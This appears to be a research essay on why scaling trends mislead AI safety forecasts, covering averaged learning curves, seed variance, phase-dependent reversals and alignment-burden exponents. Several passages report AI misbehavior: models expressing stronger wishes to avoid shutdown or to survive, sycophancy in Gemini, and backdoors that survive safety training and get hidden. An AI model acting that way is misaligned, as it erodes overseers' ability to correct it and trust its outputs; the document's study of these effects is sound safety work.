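Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a network with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answers' digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by place value but did not isolate the digits that needed a carry from the column before. In the best group, 51 percent of the digits needed a carry, which is close to chance because roughly half of the columns in random sums involve one. In POLCA's best group, 97 percent of the digits needed one. About 36 percent of POLCA's groups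 changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss curve had flattened, compared with none of the groups from the ordinary curves.

Both comparisons favor POLCA somewhat. It sorts the tokens separately in each direction, which makes many more groups, and the best of many groups will look purer just by chance. The definition of a hidden breakthrough also sets no minimum size, so a small late fluctuation can count. But the group of carries is hard to dismiss, because one of the two leading directions alone produced a group that was 90 percent carries.

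The method also found recognizable groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after step 3, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved one way while similar phrases, such as items in a list, moved the other.

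Such cancellation was common. In a typical direction that lowered the average loss, the estimated loss still rose for 47 percent of the digits in the arithmetic test and 53 percent of the tokens in the English test.

For a safety forecast, a jump in one direction is only indirect evidence about behavior, because two directions can change sharply and offset each other, leaving the model's answers the same. POLCA is also harder to use on large models because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

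### A jump that shows in the overall loss

Some jumps are large enough to appear in the average. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* examines BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In three runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, the overall loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps.

The drop had two parts. First, some of the model's attention heads began to focus on grammatical neighbors, such as a verb's object. The loss kept falling, and soon afterward the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammar helps predict many words, which probably explains why predictions of so many tokens improved together and the average loss dropped abruptly.

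To test whether the attention pattern was necessary, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss whenever the model attended to grammatical neighbors. With this penalty, the model never developed the more complex grammatical abilities. When they rewarded the pattern instead, the model improved faster early in training but was worse later.

A model penalized for only the first 3,000 steps was better at 100,000 steps than one trained normally, although the advantage faded with longer training. The researchers think that the grammatical pattern competes with another useful strategy, which the model can learn sooner when the pattern is suppressed. Under the lasting penalty, the loss did break earlier, at around 6,000 steps.

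The threshold for an ability depends on the training method as well as the data. Changing the method can move or prevent a jump, and an extrapolation from earlier models would miss this.

### Averaged learning curves in psychology

Psychologists ran into the same problem decades ago. People get faster with practice, but the gains shrink over time, and for many tasks the averaged times follow a power law. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that a power law fit all 15 sets of averaged data they compared better than an exponential curve did. Researchers came to call this pattern the *power law of practice* and built theories of the mind to explain it.

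Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged the power law of practice in 2000. They refitted 7,910 learning series from 475 people separately and found that exponential curves usually fitted better, so the power law was largely a product of averaging.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves how this can happen. Let a learner's chance of error after practice time t be e^(−μt), where μ is the learner's rate. Learners differ, so suppose that their rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with shape k and mean k/b. The average over learners is then

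∫ e^(−μt) · [b^k μ^(k−1) e^(−bμ) / Γ(k)] dμ = (1 + t/b)^−k

The term in square brackets is the gamma density, and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the density add up to 1. The result is a power law, though every learner follows an exponential. With k = b = 1, the average rate is 1, and the curves compare like this:

| Practice time | Average error over all learners | Error of a learner with the average rate |
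|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.01% |

The average improves more slowly over time because fast learners soon stop making errors, and the errors that remain come mostly from slow learners. No individual slows down in this way. A forecaster who used the average to predict one person's error rate at time 9 would predict 10 percent, which is about a thousand times too high for someone with a learning rate of 1. It is far too low for someone with a learning rate of 0.05, who would still be wrong 64 percent of the time.

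An exponential curve can hide jumps. If a student learns each foreign word in a single moment, and the chance of learning it is constant over time, the share of words still unknown falls exponentially.

The averaged curve is also weak evidence about how the rates are distributed. Only gamma-distributed rates give exactly this power law, but rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or following half of a normal distribution, soon give nearly the same curve. In simulations with exponential learners, a power law fitted the average better than an exponential once there were more than a few people, unless their rates were almost identical.

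Later studies found that individual curves aren't always smooth either. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analyzed 25,280 curves from Lumosity, an online brain-training program, each with 500 scores on one of four tasks. For every task, a single power law explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the average curve. But only 14 to 22 percent of individuals, depending on the task, were best described by one smooth curve, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*. The rest were best described by two or more successive power laws. People typically scored slightly worse at the start of a new one and then better than before, which Donner and Hardy interpret as a change of strategy.

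In simulations, the fitting method wrongly split 18 percent of curves that had only one piece. That error rate is too low to explain the result, but the simulations assumed that noise in one score was independent of noise in the next. If people have good and bad weeks, some of the extra pieces may reflect those weeks rather than new strategies.

Experiments on mental arithmetic give more direct evidence about strategies. In one series, people reported whether they would calculate an answer or recall it from memory. When researchers averaged over people, a single power law explained at least 99.8 percent of the variation in solution times. But for individuals who used both strategies often, a separate power law for each strategy always predicted their times better than a single one. With practice, people got faster at each strategy and also gradually moved from calculation to recall, which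 was faster, but the averaged curve showed almost no sign of this shift.

The exponential has also needed revision. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, note that its earlier victory may have come partly from its greater flexibility. They reanalyzed the same experiments with a method that fits every person's curve while sharing information between people, and added a delay before learning speeds up. In their formula, the share of the possible improvement that remains after N trials is

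(τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rN))

where r is the learning rate and τ sets the delay. With τ = 0 this is an ordinary exponential. With τ = 1,000 and r = 0.1, 98 percent of the improvement still remains after 30 trials, half after 69 and 2 percent after 110, so a smooth formula can produce something close to a jump. This delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the tasks.

The dispute continues. Musfeld, Souza and Oberauer point out that individual curves can be step-like, with steps at different times for different people, as in the threshold model from the start of this section. Rickard and others set out to compare the delayed exponential with an account in which people calculate at a constant speed until they begin to recall answers. But all of these researchers fit models to each person's data, and a group average can't show which of their theories is right.

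### Training runs that succeed or fail

Developers usually train one model at each size, so a scaling trend may compare a lucky run with an unlucky one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures this effect by training the same small models hundreds of times with different random seeds.

In one task, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In another, they had to count from one number to another, training on sequences of up to 30 numbers and being tested on sequences of 60. The researchers trained 200 models of each size for addition and 250 for counting, and varied the number of layers and the network's width separately.

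The smallest addition models all failed. At three layers, or a width of two attention heads, the results suddenly split into two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failures. As models grew further, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs became the majority. A developer who trained one model per size would probably have seen a jump there too.

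The runs still split under a continuous metric, the loss on each answer's worst token. On another task, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster (p < 0.001).

The average over runs is a mixture. If p(x) is the chance that a run at scale x succeeds, s(x) is the average score of successful runs and f(x) is the average score of failed ones, then

average(x) = p(x) s(x) + [1 − p(x)] f(x)

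This is the pooled formula from the section on statistics, with successful and failed runs as the two groups. A change in p is a composition effect. Skills with fixed thresholds can only add to the average as scale grows, but p(x) can fall, because every model size gets a new set of runs. The average can then get worse while successful runs get better:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
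| Chance of success | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Score of successful runs | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Score of failed runs | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average over all runs | 50% | 31% | 79% |

Something similar happened in the counting task when the researchers kept the depth at four layers and made the models wider. Average accuracy fell and then recovered, but the average among runs that scored above 50 percent rose throughout, so the U shape came from the changing share of such runs. Making the models deeper didn't produce a U. This one artificial task doesn't show that the U-shaped trends in large language models have the same cause. Distractor tasks could also explain those trends, and researchers can't tell the two explanations apart with a single run per model size.

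The researchers also trained models to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which fails on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Models with three layers followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70 percent on sentences where the rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 percent.

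The failed six-layer runs had learned a wrong rule that fitted the training examples as well as the correct one. A test with similar examples wouldn't have distinguished them from the successful runs. When larger models learned the wrong rule, they followed it more consistently than smaller ones did. If a training method sometimes produces a safe disposition and sometimes an unsafe one that looks the same in training, the average over runs describes neither outcome.

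### One large model at each size

Hundreds of runs are possible only with small models. To get closer to models used in practice, the researchers took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent, some runs failed the same way, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around or above guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around or above guessing with the 10 percent mixture.

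Across 80 seeds, the language modeling loss formed a single smooth cluster, even though the loss on MMLU did not. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has an independent 50 percent chance of learning each of 1,000 equally important skills. Two runs would differ on about 500 of them, but their average scores would typically differ by only about 2 percentage points. A developer could therefore repeat a training run and get almost the same loss but a model with different abilities.

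A developer with one run per size would have trouble interpreting what it sees. Imagine four model sizes at which the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent. The chance rises steadily, but single runs would give very different pictures:

| What the four runs show | Probability |
|---|---|
| A jump at the second size | 15% |
| A jump at the third size | 34% |
| A jump at the fourth size | 23% |
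| The skill appears and is then missing from a larger model | 25% |
| All four have it, or none do | 4% |

In this example, all the developers would use the same method, but a quarter would report that the skill had gotten worse, and the rest would mostly disagree about the scale at which it emerged.

One model's lack of an ability is weak evidence about what models of that size can do. If one training run fails to produce the ability, the true success rate could still be as high as 95 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Five failures in a row only lower that limit to 45 percent. In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did. So a safety team that finds no dangerous ability in its model can't assume that another developer's model of the same size lacks it, or that its own model would still lack it after retraining.

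A developer can use the mixture formula to make a better forecast by training small models, estimating the chance of success and the score of successful runs separately, and extrapolating each. This takes many runs. If the true chance is 10 percent, 200 runs give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but five runs give about 13. Even a perfect forecast would give only the probability that the next large model succeeds, though signs during that model's training may narrow it down.

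It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. The addition and counting models could each train on a single graphics card within hours, and their tests used longer problems than their training did. Performance varies much more between runs on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, so these tasks were likely to show large differences. A frontier model also trains on far more examples of most skills, and the MMLU experiment suggests that more examples make success more reliable.

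The Qwen2.5 experiment uses real language models but only imitates separate training runs. All 80 copies kept the same pretrained lower layers, which would tend to make them more alike than models trained from scratch. The short retraining on few relevant examples would tend to make them less alike, so the net bias could go either way. The main split was also between models that could follow the answer format and models that could not, which matters less than whether they knew the answers. The comparison between sizes isn't quite fair, because the larger models went through the training data five times and the smaller ones twice.

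## Trends that change sign between training phases

A developer can scale up a model by using more compute for pretraining, for preference training (which rewards answers that people prefer), or for reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and math. It can also use more compute at *inference*, when the finished model runs, so that the model reasons longer before it answers. A single figure for scale adds some or all of these together. If one makes a behavior more common and another makes it rarer, the trend depends on how the developer divides its compute, and it can reverse when that division changes.

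### Two phases with opposite effects

Suppose that the rate of some unwanted behavior rises by 2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute (P). It falls by 3 points with each tenfold increase in post-training compute (R), which covers everything between pretraining and release. Then

change in rate = 2 log10(P₂/P₁) − 3 log10(R₂/R₁)

where 1 marks the older model and 2 the newer one. The developer first multiplies pretraining by ten and leaves post-training alone, so the rate rises by 2 points. For the next model, it doubles pretraining and multiplies post-training by ten. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so the rate changes by 0.6 − 3, or −2.4 points:

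| | Pretraining (10^24 FLOPs) | Post-training (10^24 FLOPs) | Total (10^24 FLOPs) | Rate of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10% |
| Model B | 10 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 12% |
| Model C | 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 9.6% |

Neither effect changed, but a forecaster who extended the line through models A and B would expect a rate of 12.6 percent from model C. Total compute does not reveal the reversal, because post-training makes up only 0.5 percent of model C's total.

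More generally, suppose post-training compute grows by a factor of 10^k for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The rate then changes by 2 − 3k points, so it rises if k is below 2/3 and falls if k is above 2/3. The sign of the trend therefore depends on how the developer budgets compute between the two phases. This is similar to a composition effect, except that every model goes through both phases, so there are no separate groups to average.

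The formula assumes that the phases act independently, which may be wrong. If post-training works better on larger models, the formula needs another term:

rate = b + 2x − 3y − cxy

Here x and y are the base-10 logarithms of pretraining and post-training compute relative to a reference model, b is that model's rate, and c is a positive constant. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute now changes the rate by 2 − cy points. If c is 1, that increase raises the rate by 2 points at the reference amount of post-training compute, has no effect at 100 times that amount, and lowers the rate beyond that. This is a crossover interaction, which researchers can find only by varying the two phases separately.

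### Model size and preference training in 2022

Three teams at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2022. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters and were much weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly useful as evidence that the effect of model size can depend on the training phase.

Ethan Perez's team asked models for an opinion after a user had described his or her own views. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's views, and preference training did not remove this tendency. In the same study, more preference training made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. So a later training phase doesn't always correct what an earlier one produced, and it can add new problems.

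Yuntao Bai's team studied the *alignment tax*, the capability that a model loses when developers train it to behave well. According to the review of earlier work in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, preference training lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters on tests without worked examples in the prompt. It raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, an effect the researchers called an "alignment bonus". A developer who had measured the tax only on small models would have wrongly predicted lower scores for large ones. The tax also depends on the training method. OpenAI greatly reduced a similar one in its InstructGPT models by mixing some pretraining into preference training.

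Deep Ganguli's team studied *red-teaming*, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. They compared three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and four types of model:

- a plain language model
- a model with a prompt that told it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that generated several answers and returned the least harmful ones
- a model with preference training

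The preference-trained models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed a flat trend. But with only three sizes, small changes in either direction could have gone undetected in those three types.

Other safety problems get harder to train away as models grow. A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that makes a model misbehave. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also cites experiments in which backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. Those experiments also found that training against attacks could teach a model to hide its trigger. Developers therefore can't assume from the red-teaming result that safety training generally works better on larger models.

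### Sycophancy in two generations of Gemini

In Google's Gemini models, the effect of size on sycophancy seems to have changed sign between generations. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts designed to draw out sycophancy. Keough tested each prompt with no added instruction, with a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement, and with a longer reasoning procedure. Another run of a Gemini model then scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise).

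Pro is the larger type of model and Flash the smaller. Their mean scores were:

| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 2.5, all prompts and conditions | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Generation 3.0, all prompts and conditions | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| Generation 2.5, demands for praise with no added instruction | 4.15 | 3.66 |
| Generation 3.0, demands for praise with no added instruction | 3.19 and 3.29 (two versions) | 2.64 |

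Over all prompts, Pro was worse than Flash by 0.23 points in generation 2.5 and better by 0.06 points in generation 3.0. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for this change (F(1, 6486) = 18.29, p < 0.001 for the interaction between generation and model type). But the interaction is small, accounting for about 0.3 percent of the variation in scores that the two factors don't explain separately (F/(F + 6486) ≈ 0.003). The judge almost always gave scores of 1, 3 or 5, so a gap of 0.23 points is equivalent to about 12 responses in 100 moving from 1 to 3, and a gap of 0.06 points to about 3 in 100.

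The lead in generation 3.0 is also fragile. One of its two Pro versions, Pro Preview, was the main judge for the whole study and got the lowest score of all eight models, 1.42. The other scored 1.50, only 0.03 points better than Flash. Keough found no sign that the judge favored its own generation, and it scored that generation slightly more harshly, but a judge from another developer would provide a better test of such a small difference.

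The reversal also didn't extend to the prompts that drew the most sycophancy, in which users demanded praise and the model had no added instruction. On these prompts, Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in both generations, by 0.49 points in 2.5 and by 0.55 or 0.65 points in 3.0. A forecast from generation 2.5 that the larger model would be more sycophantic would have been wrong about the average for 3.0 but right about these prompts.

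Nobody outside Google knows the cause. Keough suggests that Google may have changed its preference training method between the generations but can't confirm this, and the study was not designed to identify a mechanism. Model size may also matter less here than other factors. The short instruction lowered the mean score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop more than four times the difference between Pro and Flash in generation 2.5.

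### Longer reasoning at inference

A developer can also increase compute without changing the model by letting it reason longer, which usually improves results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes results worse, and tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Their simplest task asks a question such as how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also contains between one and five distractors, which are either irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of Python code. The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the natural setup, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. These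 are the results for three of the models as reasoning got longer:

| Distractors and setup | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, controlled | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No comparable fall |
| Mathematics, natural | Similar fall | Slight fall | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Python, controlled | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | Improves | No significant change |
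| Python, natural | Smaller fall | Improves with one distractor, unclear with more | No significant change |

The same increase in reasoning therefore hurt one model and helped another on the same questions. Averaging the models' results would hide this. The models' written reasoning often turned to the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

Two other kinds of task also got worse:

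- **Predicting students' grades.** With longer reasoning, some models moved from sensible assumptions to features that had little to do with grades. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.
- **Logic puzzles with many linked clues.** All the models had trouble staying focused as their reasoning got longer.

In the natural setup, a model may write more because it is already confused, so long reasoning could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. The controlled setup avoids that problem, and DeepSeek R1's large fall disappeared there. But the controlled prompts used phrases such as "think harder", which may affect more than length, and the requested budget was only modestly related to how much the models wrote. Claude Opus 4's decline is more convincing because it appeared in both setups.

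Gema and colleagues also tested the models on safety questions, and Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned longer. These self-reports may not predict how the model would act as an agent, but they show that a safety test with short reasoning can give a different result from one with long reasoning.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily hurt performance on tasks where larger models do worse. Performance on such tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize barely declined with longer reasoning. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests also stayed high. A developer therefore can't use a test set built to find one kind of inverse scaling to rule out the other. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle these distractors better.

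### Two model sizes that change places twice

Even within one training phase, a trend can reverse more than once. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents of different sizes to play Craftax, a survival game in which players fight enemies and explore dungeons. These agents are small neural networks, not language models, and they learned entirely by reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the best results that a smaller and a larger network achieved with the same amount of compute:

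| Training compute (FLOPs) | Better network |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | Larger |
| 3 × 10^14 | Smaller |
| 10^15 | Larger |

Zheng and colleagues think the rules of the game explain the reversal. On most levels, the agent must defeat eight enemies to reach the next one, but on the first level the door is already open. Fighting is easier to learn than finding the door, so agents first earn reward by fighting. With about 3 × 10^14 FLOPs, they learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stop fighting on the first level because they no longer need to. An agent that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network. A smaller network also uses less compute per frame, so it can play more of the game on the same budget. Once the agent has to combine many skills, the larger network performs better again.

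The success rates for individual skills fit this account, since fighting became rarer just as agents began to enter the dungeon. The account is still a conjecture, based on five training runs per setting in one game, and a different learning algorithm might not behave this way. But the study shows that a behavior can rise and then fall during reinforcement learning while the agent keeps earning more reward.

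The overall trend was very regular despite the reversals. The best network size grew as C^0.43, where C is training compute. A curve fitted to budgets from 10^15 FLOPs, where the second reversal ends, to 10^17 FLOPs predicted the best size at 10^18 FLOPs to within 3 percent. When the researchers fitted separate curves for learning rate and batch size in Craftax, they left out the 10^14 FLOPs budget because of the reversal. Someone who had seen only the results at 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 FLOPs might have concluded that the best network size shrinks as compute grows.

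Average reward was hard to predict, so the researchers compared agents by how often one earned more than another in the same set of games, and converted the results into an Elo rating like those used in chess. Elo rose steadily with compute, and the researchers could predict it much more accurately. But an Elo rating doesn't show how an agent earned its reward, so it would not reveal the rise and fall of fighting.

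### Compute as an uncertain measure of scale

The examples so far treat compute as known, but outsiders usually have to estimate it for the strongest commercial models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that outside estimates of its compute had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more compute, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

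If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, a scaling trend moves sideways but keeps its slope. The slope changes when the error differs between models. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute raises the behavior by 2 points. Suppose a developer triples its compute, but outsiders believe the compute rose tenfold. The behavior rises by 0.95 points, so they would conclude that a tenfold increase adds only about 1 point.

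Anthropic's figure also combines all the phases, including reinforcement learning and other post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. This makes it a better measure of the total, but it doesn't show how much went to each phase, and that split determined the direction of the trend in the worked example. A reply in the same discussion points out that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

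Algorithmic progress creates a second problem, because the same compute yields more capability each year. Researchers often account for this by treating better methods as equivalent to extra compute, but estimates of the conversion rate differ widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability had fallen about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, an AI risk institute, gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year when post-training is included.

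If a behavior rises by 2 points for each tenfold increase in this adjusted measure of compute, here is the rise that each estimate implies over two years, even if developers use no more actual compute:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over two years | Predicted rise in the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 1.9 points |
| 6× | 36× | 3.1 points |
| 16× | 256× | 4.8 points |
| 60× | 3,600× | 7.1 points |

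The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are the most doubtful. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argues that the 60× estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models matched these two with far less compute, partly because the two were so inefficient.

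A single conversion rate may not exist. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and public training methods of different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year, well below the estimates above. One possible reason is that many new methods help little, or even hurt, at small scale and become more valuable as compute grows, as Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. The gain from a method would then depend on how much compute the developer uses.

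A better method also may not change a behavior in the same way as the compute it replaces. Filtering the training data may save a developer as much compute as a new network design, but only the filtering changes which examples of flattery or deception the model is trained on. Converting both into FLOPs leaves out this difference.

These uncertainties affect regulation as well as forecasts, because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June.

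### Why released models rarely isolate a phase

Comparing two released models gives a forecaster one equation with two unknowns. In the worked example, the behavior fell by 2.4 points after pretraining doubled and post-training rose tenfold. The true effects per tenfold increase, +2 points for pretraining and −3 for post-training, fit this result. Effects of −8 and 0 also fit, but they would mean that pretraining makes the behavior rarer and post-training does nothing. These two explanations give opposite forecasts for a developer that plans to expand only pretraining. Collecting more models doesn't help if developers always expand both phases in the same proportion, because the forecaster can then estimate only the combined slope.

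In practice, many other things change at the same time:

- **Several kinds of scale arrive together.** Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning steps within the same few months.
- **Small models learn from large ones.** Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It can then pick up habits from training phases that only the larger model went through.
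- **Run-time settings differ.** Hidden instructions and limits on reasoning can change the results without any change in training, as the short instruction did in the Gemini audit.
- **Developers respond to test results.** A model that flatters users too much in testing may get more preference training before release. The released models then understate what scale would have done by itself.

Comparing certain released models can partly separate the effects of different training phases. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's figures show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Because the Sonnet models' loss barely changed, most of their gain probably came from later phases. But the index measures capability,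 so it doesn't show whether sycophancy or deception also rose.

Pachocki describes later training methods as mostly harnessing intelligence that pretraining has already produced, which is a reason to keep the focus on pretraining. Even if he is right, a later phase can still determine what a model does with that intelligence. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a model's behavior could get worse while its pretraining loss stayed within the limit.

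To separate the phases, researchers would have to give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of post-training, test each copy with several reasoning budgets, and repeat the process at other model sizes. Outsiders can do this with open models, although usually with much less post-training than a large developer would use. Only the developer has the intermediate versions of a closed model.

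## Averages across risks and queries hide the largest one

A developer has to control many kinds of failure, and the effort each one takes can grow at its own rate. A deployed model also answers many queries, some far more likely than others to produce a failure. The kind of failure or query that matters most at large scale may have too small an effect to notice in small models or tests, so a total or an average gives little sign of it.

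### Effort that grows at a different rate for each risk

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Jeremy Canale asks how much effort it takes to bring a model to a fixed safety target, such as false answers to at most 10 percent of questions. For each risk r, Canale supposes that this effort, which the paper calls the alignment burden, is a power law in model size:

B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r)

Here a_r sets the level and α_r sets how fast the effort grows. Researchers could measure effort as the number of failures a fixed search finds, the data or compute needed to correct them, or the capability the model loses in the process. The exponent α_r depends on the risk, the training method and the test, so a better training method can change it.

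If safety work grows as a power of model size N and the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the work takes a shrinking share of the budget when the exponent is below 1. When the exponent is above 1, the share grows until the budget runs out. This threshold changes if the budget grows at another rate. For example, a developer that increases training data in proportion to model size uses compute proportional to N², so a safety budget that is a fixed share of compute could keep up with any exponent below 2.

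A planner who looks only at total effort sees a sum of power laws, F(N) = Σ a_r N^(α_r), and such a sum bends upward on log-log axes. The proof has four steps:

1. The *effective exponent*, α_eff = d ln F / d ln N, is the local slope of the total on log-log axes.
2. Let w_r = a_r N^(α_r) / F be risk r's share of the total. Differentiating the sum gives α_eff = Σ w_r α_r, so the effective exponent is an average of the risks' exponents, weighted by their shares.
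3. Risks with above-average exponents gain share as N grows: dw_r / d ln N = w_r (α_r − α_eff).
4. The effective exponent therefore changes at the rate Σ α_r w_r (α_r − α_eff), which equals Σ w_r (α_r − α_eff)².

The last expression is the weighted variance of the exponents, so it is never negative and is zero only if all the exponents are equal. The bend comes entirely from changes in the mix of risks, since each risk keeps its own exponent.

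Suppose one risk takes 100 N^0.4 units of effort and another takes N^1.2, with N in arbitrary units:

| Model size (N) | First risk | Second risk | Total | Effective exponent | Total per unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.41 | 101 |
| 10 | 251 | 16 | 267 | 0.45 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 631 | 251 | 882 | 0.63 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,585 | 3,981 | 5,566 | 0.97 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 3,981 | 63,096 | 67,077 | 1.15 | 6.7 |
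| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1.19 | 10.1 |

The two risks take equal effort at N = 316, where the effective exponent is 0.8. The exponent passes 1 at about N = 1,250. Safety effort grows more slowly than the model up to that size and faster beyond it.

A forecaster who had measured only the first three sizes would fit a straight line with a slope of 0.47. The line is within 8 percent of all three points, so the forecaster would see no problem with it. At N = 100,000 it predicts a total of about 22,000, but the actual total is 46 times larger. Using the average of the two exponents, 0.8, doesn't help either, because the term with the larger exponent eventually dominates the total.

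The error grows if nobody detects the fastest-growing risk. Canale illustrates this with a toy model of four risks with exponents of 0.6, 1, 1.15 and 1.3. Tests never detect the last one, deception. A fit to the detected failures of small models gives an exponent of 0.91, which is 0.39 below the exponent of 1.3 at which total failures eventually grow. Of that gap, 0.24 comes from the bend in the curve and 0.15 from the undetected risk. Canale chose the exponents for illustration, so these numbers are not estimates for any real model.

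The proof also depends on every risk following a power law with a fixed exponent. If a fast-growing risk levels off or disappears in larger models, a curve fitted to small models can overestimate the total.

### Two preregistered measurements

Canale has estimated some real exponents in two studies, and published the analysis plan for each before looking at the results.

The first study reanalyzes public data from Howe and colleagues, who trained Pythia models of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on text classification tasks such as recognizing spam. In each of several rounds, they searched automatically for added text that would make the model answer wrongly, then trained the model on a mix of clean and attacked examples. Canale measured how much compute this defense needed before attacks succeeded at most 10 percent of the time, with accuracy on clean text no more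 than 2 points below its starting value.

All 16 runs on the spam task reached the target. The compute they needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.78, but fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3 percent in the smallest model to 0.03 percent in the largest. Three other tasks had exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although one of those was too uncertain to classify. But when Howe's team trained the models against a weaker attack, no model reached the target against the stronger attack, so the team could not estimate an exponent.

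The main weakness is that the training method changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, which probably made the small models look more expensive and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their results alone are consistent with an exponent anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

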